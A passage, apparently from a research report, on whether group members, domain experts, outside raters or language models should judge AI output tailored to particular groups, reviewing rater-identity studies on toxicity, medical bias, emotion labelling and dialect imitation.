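Independence helps with the evaluation of a single product for a single group. A public health service that orders leaflets in several dialects has a further problem, because it wants to know whether the system serves all the speakers equally well. Suppose that speakers of dialect A give their leaflets an average of 4.4 out of 5, and speakers of dialect B give theirs 3.6. The leaflets in B may be worse, or the speakers of B may be harder to please. In the simplest model,

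score = q + l,

where q is the quality of a group's leaflets and l is the leniency of the people rating them. The gap of 0.8 is then

(q_A − q_B) + (l_A − l_B),

and if each group rates only its own leaflets, the scores cannot show how much of the gap is due to quality. If one outside panel rates both sets, l is the same for both and cancels out. The gap that remains is a difference in quality, at least as the panel sees it.

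If dialect A is closer to the standard language, outsiders may find it easier to follow and score it higher for that reason alone. They would then be applying one standard to both groups, but that standard would favour A.

Members of both groups can make their ratings more comparable without outsiders by also rating a few of the same items. Suppose speakers of A rate a set of leaflets in the standard language at 4.0, and speakers of B rate the same set at 3.4. If those leaflets suit both groups equally well, leniency accounts for 0.6 points of the original gap and quality for only 0.2. That assumption may be wrong too, especially if speakers of B find the standard language harder to read.

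### People the group overlooks

External evaluators may also notice people whom members and makers forget. This is partly why Scriven proposed goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator does not know a programme's stated goals, or ignores them, and investigates what happened. Youker, Zielinski and colleagues compared this with goal-based evaluation in a case study, and people who used the evaluations reported that the goal-free version could widen the range of outcomes considered. Their impressions are modest evidence, but the mechanism makes sense. An evaluator who knows that a congregation's leaflet is supposed to attract young families will probably count young families. One who doesn't know its purpose has to find out who reads it and how it affects them, and may therefore talk to people outside the congregation, such as members of a neighbouring one.

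A group can overlook some of its own members. In a small congregation, a woman who finds the AI-written guidance on marriage humiliating may not want to tell a panel that includes her husband's cousin. *Lessons from insiders* (2023), which reviews the debate over whether researchers should belong to the populations they study, mentions people who would rather discuss personal matters with a "professional stranger" than with someone from their own circle. Helpers interviewed about community work for *Informal and formal mental health* said that those from elsewhere brought a fresh perspective but often didn't understand the context. Local helpers had earned people's trust, but they were so involved in the community that the work weighed heavily on them.

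### Whether outsiders are neutral

Critics of external evaluation doubt that any evaluator is neutral. *Beyond hegemonic orders and ‘happy objects’* (2026) restates the feminist view that nobody's knowledge comes from a neutral position. An evaluator who grew up speaking the standard language may find a leaflet written in dialect unprofessional and mistake that reaction for a judgement about quality. Even if she is independent and judges every dialect the same way, her verdict is still the majority's opinion of how people ought to talk.

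An outside evaluator may also never hear the information that would correct her mistakes. *How to Study Religion?* (2023) notes that religious groups exclude outsiders from many activities and conversations, probably including the most important ones. An evaluator who has seen only the public parts of a festival may approve a picture of it that members would find absurd.

Defenders can reply that having a point of view is different from having a stake. The evaluator who dislikes dialect gains nothing if the leaflet fails, so she may change her mind when someone explains the problem, while a manager whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason not to. They can also choose outsiders who probably don't share her prejudice, such as speakers of a third dialect, though these will have prejudices of their own. Evaluators can also give reasons. If one writes "unprofessional" beside a particular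 sentence, a member can dispute that much more easily than a score of 2 out of 5 with no explanation.

These replies make majority opinion easier to detect, but they don't guarantee that anyone will detect it. If every evaluator on the panel grew up with the standard language, they may all find the label "unprofessional" too obvious to need defending. Someone who disagrees has to see the evaluators' reasons and be able to challenge them.

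### Merton's insiders and outsiders

The sociologist Robert Merton considered both sides' claims in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), when American universities were arguing about who could properly study Black history and society. His main example was the advocates of a "black social science", but he noted that people made similar claims for their own sex, age group, religion or nation. He thought such claims become more common during conflict, when groups grow more self-conscious. People then tend to explain an opponent's ideas by the interests behind them and stop asking whether the ideas are true. In such a dispute, autistic workers might dismiss the coach's warning about disclosure because it came from a coach, and nobody would check how often disclosure goes badly.

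The insider doctrine, as Merton called it, holds that members of a group have special access to knowledge about it. In the strong version, they have a monopoly on that knowledge, because outsiders cannot acquire it however hard they try. In the weaker version, members have privileged access, so outsiders can learn the same things but with more difficulty or a greater risk of error. Only the strong version would disqualify a hearing linguist from judging sign language.

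The outsider doctrine holds, conversely, that loyalty, habit and self-interest distort members' view of their own group, so only someone detached from the group can see it accurately. Its classic figure is the stranger described by the German sociologist Georg Simmel in *The Stranger*, someone who "comes today and stays tomorrow", such as a trader who settles in a town where other people already own all the land. Simmel argues that the stranger deals with everyone but has no ties of kinship or old loyalty to anyone, and is therefore freer to judge without prejudice. His example is the Italian cities that recruited their judges from elsewhere because every native was caught up in family interests and factions. He also observes that people confide in strangers things they hide from those close to them.

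Simmel's stranger supports the outsider doctrine less than it may seem to. He describes the stranger's objectivity as a mixture of nearness and remoteness, indifference and involvement, and treats the stranger as part of the group. He remarks that the inhabitants of Sirius are not strangers to us, because we have no relation with them. A rater who has never met an autistic person and spends forty seconds on each answer is remote but not near, and so lacks half of what Simmel thought made the stranger objective. The Italian judges, by contrast, had to live in the city while they served, and officials usually examined their conduct before they left.

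Merton himself argues that both doctrines sort people by a single characteristic, when everybody has many. He calls all of a person's characteristics together a status set. A Deaf Catholic grandfather who works as a plumber is an insider in at least four respects and an outsider in many others. If only Deaf people can judge output for Deaf people, then by the same reasoning only Deaf Catholics can judge output for Deaf Catholics, and only Deaf Catholic grandfathers can judge output for Deaf Catholic grandfathers. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide a population into 16 types, and ten divide it into 1,024. Taken to its conclusion, the insider doctrine lets each person judge only for himself. The outsider doctrine has the same problem, since nobody is an outsider in every respect. The hearing evaluator may also be Catholic, and so share the grandfather's feelings about a picture of a saint.

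Some people are both insiders and outsiders of the same group. Collins (1986), in *Learning from the Outsider Within*, applied the phrase "outsider within" to Black domestic workers who, much like Wylie's Blanche, knew white families intimately but could never belong to them. According to *The Outsider Within. Anticolonial Critiques of Humanity and the Cosmopolitan Vision* (2025), Collins drew on Simmel for the advantages of this position: a particular kind of objectivity, other people's willingness to confide in the outsider, and an ability to see patterns that those immersed in the group miss. An autistic engineer at an AI company could have similar advantages in judging the company, though she also depends on it for her salary.

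Merton's argument counts against the claim that only one group can judge, but it doesn't show that membership makes no difference. The grandfather may still be far more likely than a hearing evaluator to know whether an animated signer is legible, whatever else the two have in common. Members can therefore claim to be better judges of particular questions. Domain experts can make similar limited claims about doses, and external evaluators about conflicts of interest.

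None of these claims holds for judges who haven't studied the group. Max Weber argued that one need not be Caesar to understand Caesar. *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words* includes Merton's dry comment that sociologists sometimes behave as though they need not even study Caesar. Merton was just as wary of outsiders who try too hard to belong. Minding the Campus quotes his description of the converted outsider who becomes "more royalist than the king". An external evaluator anxious to seem sensitive might likewise flag as demeaning a phrase that members use about themselves every day.

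Merton ended by urging insiders and outsiders to give up their exclusive claims and exchange what they know. Psychology already had a good example. In the 1940s a gay former student urged Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist who was not gay, to study men like him, since researchers had mostly seen gay men in clinics and prisons. Hooker later gave standard personality tests to 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men and asked leading experts on the tests to pick out the gay men from the results. She reported in 1957 that they did no better than chance. The student had seen that psychologists were studying the wrong people, and Hooker knew how to design a study they would respect. The experts may well have shared their profession's opinion of gay men, but it could not affect their scores because they did not know whose answers they were reading.

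## How far the judges' verdicts differ

If members, domain experts and external evaluators nearly always gave the same verdicts, companies could ask whoever was cheapest, and the dispute over who should judge would matter little in practice. Most of the evidence on how far they differ concerns harm, such as whether a post is toxic to a group or whether a medical answer is biased. Much less of it concerns advice or leaflets that a system has made for a group. A rater-identity effect is a difference in ratings of the same item that is associated with who the rater is. Its size and even its direction vary across studies.

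### Toxic posts

Suvarna and colleagues collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts from 828 people in the United States. Each post was about one of eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican or Muslim people, or women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. The posts came from a collection of machine-written text, and 2,520 of them were single statements. For the other 4,302, the researchers had GPT-4o write a comment before the statement and another after it.

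Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it missed harm when only members find a post toxic, and amplified harm when only outsiders do. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were about equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

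A figure of 27.5 per cent sounds large, but small panels often disagree even when they come from the same crowd. Suppose half the posts are mild ones that 10 per cent of people would call toxic, and half are harsher ones that 70 per cent would. Two panels of three, drawn from that one crowd, each decide by majority. A panel calls a mild post toxic with probability 0.028 and a harsher one with probability 0.784, so the share of posts on which the panels split is

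½ × 2(0.028)(0.972) + ½ × 2(0.784)(0.216) ≈ 0.20.

Krippendorff's alpha in such a crowd would be about 0.38, which is within the range of 0.30 to 0.47 that Suvarna and colleagues report for different groups. The comparison is rough because they averaged scores instead of counting votes. Still, much of the 27.5 per cent probably comes from the ordinary unreliability of panels of three.

Chance does not explain the direction of the differences, however. Two panels drawn from the same crowd would miss and amplify harm about equally often, but here amplified harm was clearly more common for several groups. A statistical test on the scores also found a difference between members and outsiders (p < 0.01). Rater identity does affect the verdicts in these data, but less than the headline figure suggests.

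The words "missed" and "amplified" are accurate only if the members are right, and the researchers' test for models also treats the members' verdicts as correct. Existing moderation systems matched those verdicts on 63.6 per cent of posts on average. A model trained on members' ratings did better than any of them, but this result shows only that a model can learn the members' verdicts. The question was about the opinion of the whole target group, so a much larger sample of members would show how well three members had estimated it.

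### Conversations with a chatbot

Weidinger and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a difference in the opposite direction. In January 2024 they had people try to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules, in 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns. Two raters judged each conversation, and a third arbitrated when their ratings were far apart. The researchers report that in conversations attacking a group defined by race, gender or both, members of the group judged that the chatbot had broken a rule in 45 per cent of cases, and outsiders in 30 per cent.

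The paper's own table gives the outsiders' rate as 39 per cent. For hate speech, the rates are 50 per cent for members and 41 for outsiders, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes, they are 44 and 41, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.37). Even the 39 per cent is odd, since pooling two rates of 41 should give 41.

The combined comparison's p-value of 0.01 fits a six-point gap better than a fifteen-point one. A six-point gap would produce that value with about 900 ratings from each side. With that many ratings, a fifteen-point gap would produce a p-value below one in a billion, and it would reach 0.01 with only about 140 from each side. The study probably had more than 140 per side, because it included thousands of conversations, many of them about race and gender.

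Members and outsiders also mostly rated different conversations. Members alone rated 59 per cent of them, outsiders alone rated 24 per cent, and both rated the remaining 17 per cent. If the conversations outsiders rated happened to be milder, that would be enough to produce a gap between the two groups' ratings.

The raters' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. Members more often objected when a conversation alluded to the group indirectly or praised it with a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders more often objected when the user said something offensive and the chatbot didn't challenge it, and they more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to find no fault with the chatbot. This suggests that members and outsiders were partly looking for different things, in which case the difference between their average rates would understate how often they disagreed.

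It is unclear why outsiders saw more harm than members did in the posts but less in the conversations. Length may be part of the explanation. Offence in a bare statement about a group is easy for outsiders to see, and they may overreact to it, whereas a 16-turn conversation can convey offence through an allusion that outsiders may miss. The posts offer some support for this, because adding the invented comments increased missed harm on average, although amplified harm remained more common. But this is a guess, because the two studies also differed in their groups, raters and questions.

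The direction of the difference between members and outsiders can change within one set of items. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, had 12 people mark the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them dense with features of African American English. Three of the raters were African Americans who spoke the dialect. They generally saw more emotion than the nine outsiders, except that the outsiders saw more disgust in the tweets dense with dialect. Profanity also affected the outsiders' ratings more than the members'. An outsider may take a swear word for hostility when the writer meant it as emphasis or as a joke. However, only three raters were members, so one unusual person could skew the members' results.

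### Physicians, equity experts and consumers

Experts in neighbouring fields can differ as much as members and outsiders do. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) analysed 17,099 ratings of answers by Google's medical language models, chiefly Med-PaLM 2. The raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts (five of whom also had medical training) and 262 consumers with no training in either field. Raters reported bias if, for example, an answer was inaccurate for some groups, relied on a stereotype or failed to challenge a prejudiced premise in the question.

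One question set mixed 140 ordinary medical questions with 100 that the researchers had written to provoke biased answers. On this set, physicians reported bias in 7.8 per cent of their ratings and equity experts in 22 per cent. On EquityMedQA, a collection of seven sets of provocative questions, the rates were much closer, at 14.1 per cent for physicians and 12.6 per cent for equity experts. The mixed set alone therefore does not show that physicians generally overlook bias, and a company that tested its product on only one of these collections could misjudge how much the choice of expert matters.

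The consumers rated only the mixed set. They reported more bias than either group of experts:

| Raters | Single ratings that report bias | Answers that a majority calls biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 2% |
| Equity experts | 22% | 8% |
| Consumers | 43% | 21% |

How the ratings are combined matters here nearly as much as who gives them. The figure is 22 per cent for the equity experts' single ratings and 21 per cent for the consumers' majority verdicts, so comparing these two would suggest that the groups agreed.

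The consumers were not members in the strict sense, because the researchers did not match them to the groups in the questions. The gap between the youngest and oldest consumers was also larger than the gap between consumers as a whole and physicians. Those aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68 per cent of their ratings, and those aged 65 or over in 22 per cent, the same rate as the equity experts. Black consumers reported bias more often than White consumers, even after the researchers adjusted for age and gender. Men and women did not differ significantly.

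A group that reports bias more often is not necessarily more accurate, and Pfohl and colleagues had no answer key to check the ratings against. But they included nine questions about known racial misconceptions in medicine. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients. Five physicians and five equity experts rated that answer. Only one in each group reported bias, so the two groups reported it at the same rate even though most raters in both were wrong.

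### What a gap between panels says about one rater

A difference between two panels can matter a great deal to a company and still say very little about any single rater. Suppose that members and outsiders supply equal numbers of verdicts, and take the larger of the two gaps that Weidinger and colleagues report, 45 per cent against 30. Overall, 37.5 per cent of verdicts are then "broken". The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is p(1 − p), here 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. Each group's rate lies 0.075 away from the overall rate, so the share of the variance that membership explains is

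0.075² / 0.234 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 per cent.

With the table's figures, 45 against 39, the share is 0.4 per cent.

The larger gap would still be serious for the company. Over 1,000 conversations, a member would be expected to call a rule broken 450 times and an outsider 300 times. But knowing whether a rater is a member doesn't help one guess their verdict on a conversation one hasn't read. The best guess is "not broken" for both groups, because members say so 55 per cent of the time and outsiders 70 per cent. That guess is right 62.5 per cent of the time overall, whether or not one knows who is a member.

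The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual is like from the average of her group. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. In the American census of 1930, states with more immigrants tended to have higher literacy, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the United States. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

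Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 people of whether online comments were toxic to test how much a rater's group helps to predict her ratings. One model learned each rater's habits from her other ratings. A second also had a component shared by raters of the same gender, age bracket, education or sexual orientation. A third was built like the second, but the researchers shuffled raters into the groups at random. The model with real groups predicted ratings no better than the one with random groups. For ratings by women, for instance, all three models had an average F1 of about 0.62.

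This does not show that membership is irrelevant. The models had already learned from each person's own ratings, so knowing a person's group could help only if it added information those ratings lacked. The comments also covered many subjects, so women were often rating comments that had nothing to do with women. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to be more useful when the content concerns the raters' own groups, as it does with group-tailored output.

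### Wording, traits and individual habits

Membership explains little of a single rating, and the most obvious other explanation is the item being rated. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined this in *Who and What?*, using four datasets of offensive or hateful language. They considered up to 5,264 possible effects, including features of the text, traits of the rater and combinations of the two. Their method pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero, so only the clearer ones remain.

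In two of the datasets, no rater trait held up by itself, and most of the effects that did hold up were features of wording, such as the number of hateful words. The other two datasets give much less support to the idea that wording matters more than the rater. In one, how much importance raters placed on protecting vulnerable people held up by itself, but no feature of wording did. In the other, the effects that held up across all the samples were raters' opinions of the particular comment, such as whether they would be fine with seeing it. Those opinions hardly explain the rating, since they are close to being the same judgement.

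In three of the four, scores depended on combinations of wording and rater traits. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', and women appeared to rate slurs related to prostitution more severely than men did. One would expect this pattern if membership matters for some items but not for most.

Maurer and colleagues traced one of the surviving combinations, Hindu raters' apparent leniency towards posts full of slang and misspellings, to a coincidence in which posts had gone to which raters. A study can rule out such accidents by having every rater score every item. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Features of the requests explained 27 per cent of the variance in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9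 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. People who had more experience of abuse online gave higher scores, while race had no clear effect by itself.

The result is even more lopsided for tweets about women. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in whether raters called them sexist. Demographics and unexplained variation together made up the other 8 per cent, but even a share that small can include a very large difference for some raters. The odds that a rater from Africa would call a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If a rater in the comparison group had an even chance of calling a tweet sexist, an African rater's chance would be about 6 per cent.

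These shares also depend on which items the researchers chose. If the items range from harmless to appalling, they will account for a large share whoever rates them, because nearly everyone can tell the extremes apart. If the researchers drop the extremes, the raters' share rises even though nobody's ratings have changed. Li and colleagues included many borderline requests but still covered the whole range. The relevant set may be narrow for group-tailored output, since a company will usually have removed the appalling answers before asking anyone to judge the rest.

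When the items are all much alike, differences between individual raters can outweigh differences between the items. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a test in which three people rated the emojis that AI systems had chosen to fit various sentences. Differences between the raters accounted for 22 per cent of the total variation, and differences between the systems for only 0.7 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which rater the researchers left out. So people may differ greatly even where their demographic groups barely differ, and a study that compares three members with three outsiders can easily confuse individual differences with group differences.

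### Small averages and large disagreements

A small average effect may also hide strong disagreement about particular items. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed eight datasets of safety ratings in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They assigned raters to cultural zones by country, using a map based on the World Values Survey. After adjusting for demographic traits such as age and gender, they found that a rater's zone still helped to predict her ratings in six datasets. But zone alone accounted for only about 5 per cent, on average, of the differences between raters in overall strictness.

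They then sorted countries into four quadrants by two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. They looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. In most of the datasets, about one item in ten fit. One was a comment expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asking how many decades it would need to wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

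The one-in-ten figure is rough. For most of the datasets, any score above "completely safe" counted as unsafe, and a quadrant needed only three raters to be included. When Saakyan and colleagues required more certainty, the share fell to about 3 per cent. Shuffling the raters among the quadrants and counting again would show how many such items turn up by chance.

Even so, their two results are compatible. Take the smaller gap from the chatbot study, with members at 45 per cent and outsiders at 39, and consider two ways in which it might come about:

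- Members are six points more likely than outsiders to object to every conversation. Membership explains about 0.4 per cent of the variance, and few panels would change their verdict.
- On nine conversations in ten, members and outsiders are equally likely to object. On the tenth, 80 per cent of members object and 20 per cent of outsiders do. The average gap is still six points, but on those conversations membership explains 36 per cent of the variance, and the two panels reach opposite verdicts.

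A company could deal with the first case by making its outsiders' cutoff slightly stricter. In the second case, a stricter cutoff would fail many harmless conversations and could still pass the ones members object to. A company cannot tell from the averages which case it is in, and the chatbot study had too few conversations rated by both members and outsiders to answer that question.

Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. When Munir and colleagues had raters reflect on their own experience, the average harm rating for posts about gender hardly changed (2.88, against 2.94 without the reflection), but the ratings became more spread out, apparently because some raters became more severe and others more lenient. The same may happen within a group of members, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects that comparing members with outsiders obscures such differences.

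### How to settle the size of the effect

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be autistic or Muslim, but they can randomize which group an item concerns. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment with people who did and did not believe in climate change. Participants saw equivalent comments aimed either at their own camp or at the other one. They flagged 56.5 per cent of the abuse aimed at their own camp and 48.6 per cent of that aimed at the other. The effect did not depend on which camp they belonged to, so it is hard to attribute to one camp being more sensitive or to harsher wording in the comments about that camp.

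A similar design would work for group-tailored output. An AI system could write job advice for autistic workers and for workers who stutter, and researchers could match the two sets for length, tone and number of factual mistakes. Both groups would rate both sets. Each rater would judge half the items as a member and half as an outsider, so her general strictness would cancel out. Everyone would have to answer the same question, such as whether the advice would help the workers it addresses. If members instead said whether it would help them personally, researchers could not separate the effect of membership from the effect of the question.

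The analysis should separate the average effect of membership from its variation between items. A simple model is

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + (β + c_j)M_ij + e_ij,

where y_ij is rater i's score for item j, μ is the overall average, a_i is the rater's strictness or leniency, b_j is the item's general quality and e_ij is what remains. M_ij is 1 if the rater belongs to the item's group and 0 if she doesn't. β is the average effect of membership, and c_j is the amount by which the effect on item j departs from that average. If β is six points and the c_j are all near zero, members are slightly stricter or more lenient across the board. If the c_j vary widely, members and outsiders disagree sharply about some of the items, and someone should find out what those have in common.

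Such a study would need many raters as well as many items. Suppose that physicians' individual rates of reporting bias have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that the same is true of equity experts. Panels of 11 and 9, as in the medical study, would then differ by chance with a standard error of

15 × √(1/11 + 1/9) ≈ 6.7 points,

however many answers they rated. A gap of ten points could easily appear where the two professions did not differ at all. With 200 raters on each side, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

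*Two Emojis of Difference* gives a more general way to plan a panel. When every rater scores every system's output for every item, the reliability of the comparison between systems is

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sr/n_r + σ²_ps/n_p + σ²_psr/(n_p n_r)).

Here σ²_s is the true variance between systems, σ²_sr reflects how much raters disagree about the systems, σ²_ps reflects how much the systems' relative merits change from item to item, and σ²_psr is the remaining variance. n_r and n_p are the numbers of raters and items. G would be 1 if the ranking were perfectly reliable, and in the emoji test it was 0.336. Adding items shrinks the σ²_ps and σ²_psr terms in the denominator, but only adding raters can shrink σ²_sr/n_r.

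Finding the individual items on which members and outsiders disagree takes even more raters. Researchers need about 40 from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 65 per cent against 35 per cent on a single item, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Suvarna and colleagues had three. Since 40 raters per group for every item would be expensive, researchers could use small panels to pick out suspicious items and then give those items to new raters. Some gaps in the first round will be flukes, so the raters who produced them should not be the ones to confirm them.

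The items should be a random sample of what the system produces for its users. Posts written to divide readers, like those of Munir and colleagues, are useful for finding an effect but don't reliably show how often it occurs. The choice of items can matter a lot. In the medical study, the same two professions were far apart on one set of questions and nearly level on another.

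## Whether outsiders or AI models can stand in for members

When members call a post toxic and outsiders do not, their ratings cannot show which group is right. Researchers need something independent to check both against. A reference book can settle a question about a dose of paracetamol, but for a feeling the closest equivalent is a first-party label, a judgement by the person whose text, feeling or need is in question. Studies with first-party labels are relevant to companies that are tempted to replace members with outsiders, or with a language model told to answer as a member would, because members are often scarce or expensive.

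### Reading a stranger's feelings

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States. The authors uploaded screenshots of things they had posted in the past year and ticked the emotions each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three of them matched the author's age bracket, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of those traits. Five language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same screenshots and much the same instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each panel and scored it against the author's own labels:

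| Panel | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Unmatched raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of the emotions a panel named that the author also named. Recall is the share of the emotions the author named that the panel also named. All figures are averages across emotions.

Membership helped a little. Individually, matched raters had an average F1 of 0.30 and unmatched raters 0.28, a difference that is statistically significant (p = 0.023) but would be hard to notice in practice. The gap looks much larger between panels, with the matched panel scoring 0.29 on the median post and the unmatched panel scoring 0. But a panel scores 0 whenever its majority names none of the post author's emotions, so its median drops to 0 once that happens on half the posts. A slight difference in skill can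 therefore produce a large gap between the two medians.

More importantly, neither the human raters nor the models identified authors' emotions well. The matched panel missed about seven in ten of the emotions that authors reported, and the models missed half. Panels did well when a post contained words such as "happy" or "thank you" and badly when the wording offered few clues. One author introduced a new pet with the words "He's a ringneck dove" and reported love, excitement and optimism. Other authors reported feeling neutral about posts full of emotional language. Matching raters to authors by age, gender and race doesn't give them the personal context behind a post.

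Voting may explain part of the models' lead over the matched raters. A single matched rater had an average recall of 0.39, but a majority vote of three such raters, if they were independent, would have a recall of only about 0.34. Voting would lower the models' recall much less if they mostly agreed with one another, and Li and colleagues found that they agreed more than people did. Matched raters also equalled or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race produced a statistically significant improvement in F1, but the median score did not change.

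Authors' labels are also an imperfect answer key. Some looked careless, but the researchers kept them because nobody else can verify what an author felt. An author may also have forgotten what she felt, or may have ticked "joy" where she could as easily have ticked "excitement". Asking the same authors to label the same posts again a month later would show how consistent their labels are. If they matched their earlier labels with an F1 of 0.5, the models' 0.40 would be close to the best anyone could do, but if they scored 0.95, the models' score would be very poor.

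Newer evidence also suggests that outsiders tend to underestimate what people feel. For *CAREBench* (2026), 1,000 people each described an experience and labelled their own emotions. Outsiders then labelled 500 of these accounts, with five people labelling each one. They named fewer emotions overall than the writers did and rated negative ones as slightly less intense. The researchers paid £4.20 for each first-person contribution and £1.68 for each outsider's, so five outsiders' labels for an account cost twice as much as the account and its writer's own labels.

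These results are a reason not to treat a member as a substitute for the user. An autistic rater, for example, may be only slightly better than a job coach at guessing whether a list of tips humiliated another autistic worker. The results do not apply directly to panels that judge output tailored to a group, because guessing what one stranger felt is harder than estimating what most of a group would feel, where individual quirks partly cancel out.

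### When designers guess what a group wants

Companies that fit an assistant's language to its users are also guessing about people they don't know. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested one such guess with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants watched two short videos with easily missed details and answered hard questions about them, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An assistant offered help in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect for the other. Participants could either use its response or work out the answer themselves. The researchers left out the assistant's answers and showed only its phrasing, typically a friendly offer of help and a mild hedge, so participants had to choose based on how it talked.

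The researchers predicted that people would rely on the dialect assistant more, trust it more and find it less frustrating. Speakers of African American English instead relied more on the standard English assistant, trusted it more, found it more satisfying and preferred it when asked to choose. The paper's abstract reports that both groups relied more on the standard English assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant among speakers of Queer slang (p = 0.09). Those speakers had no clear preference between the two assistants. They found the slang more frustrating but also had a stronger sense that somebody was there, and one wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!"

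The effect on reliance was small even where it was significant, at 0.12 standard deviations among speakers of African American English. If the differences between people followed a bell curve, about 55 per cent of these speakers would lean towards standard English and 45 per cent towards dialect. The analysis also covers only the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 speakers of Queer slang who noticed that the assistant was using their dialect.

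Many of the researchers speak one or both of these dialects, but they still wrongly predicted how other members would react to a machine that talked like them. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), none of the five researchers says they speak African American English, though one is familiar with it. They began by describing a series of situations to 104 Black Americans and asking how a language model should write in each. Respondents tended to choose standard English for formal uses such as email. They were more open to dialect for casual uses, and in general they liked having the option to switch. For text messages, many were content for the system to detect and follow the user's own style.

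People in the survey wanted dialect to be available, while people in the video experiment did better without it. These findings are compatible because people can want an option they seldom use. Someone may want a dialect setting because its absence implies that her way of speaking is unfit for a computer, and still choose standard English whenever she has work to do. Participants in the video experiment had no such setting, and they were answering factual questions, a task similar to those for which the survey's respondents preferred standard English.

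People answering a survey also have to imagine the product, and they may imagine good dialect. Participants in the video experiment were shown GPT-4's attempt at it. One said it sounded "like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of such language coming from a system programmed by someone who wasn't Black. Reliance also differs from liking, since a person can like an assistant and still doubt its suggestions. Among speakers of African American English, satisfaction with the dialect assistant had a correlation of 0.29 with reliance on it, so differences in satisfaction accounted for only about 8 per cent of the differences in reliance. The assistant's suggestions contained no answers, so relying on them more did not help participants.

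The two studies also used different people, so they don't show how often individuals say they want one thing and do another. A company could find out by asking users what they want, giving them the switch and recording which setting they use for each task. The record alone would not show what users want, because they may avoid a dialect setting only because the AI writes the dialect badly.

### Dialect that is too recognizable

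To check the quality of the dialect, Basoah and colleagues had kept a phrase only if at least four of five online checkers identified it as the intended dialect. But a phrase is easiest to identify when it is full of slang, so this procedure favours exaggeration. One participant complained, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly."

Sandoval and colleagues' second experiment shows the same problem more clearly. They took the openings of real interviews with Black Americans and had three language models continue them in African American English. They then asked 228 Black American raters to judge either a model's continuation or the speaker's own words. On a scale from −2 to 2, raters gave GPT-4o mini's continuations 1.01 for sounding like something a Black American would say, and the speakers' own words 0.39. For containing features of the dialect, the scores were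 1.18 and 0.18.

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' dialect is about as authentic as human speech, and raters mostly did not find it mocking or offensive. Transcripts of real speech can also read awkwardly, which may have lowered the human scores. But when an imitation scores higher than the people it imitates, caricature may be raising its score. Raters' responses to continuations of tweets showed some sign of this, as they leaned slightly towards agreeing that Llama 3's versions mocked Black speech (0.14, against −0.79 for the originals). A company that asked only whether its output "sounds like" a group could select the most stereotyped version, even if everyone on its panel were a member.

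### Models that share outsiders' mistakes

A model used as a judge can also misread emotions in dialect. Dorn and colleagues had people mark the emotions in tweets from Los Angeles and ran several AI systems on the same tweets, without telling the systems to answer as members of any group. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25 per cent of the tweets with little or no African American English and in 60 per cent of those dense with it. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate system overall, but it wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in the dialect and missed joy four times as often. The better systems agreed more with outsiders than with members on joy, anger and disgust, but more with members on love.

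"Wrongly" here means contrary to the labels of three African American raters who speak the dialect, though about a quarter of the dialect tweets were labeled by only one of them. The other tweets were judged against labels based on all the raters. That difference probably does not explain the excess of false anger, because the members generally saw more anger than the outsiders did, and the more tweets are labeled angry, the fewer chances a system has to detect anger falsely. Still, three is a small number of people to base an error rate on, which is why the researchers call their labels "silver" instead of gold.

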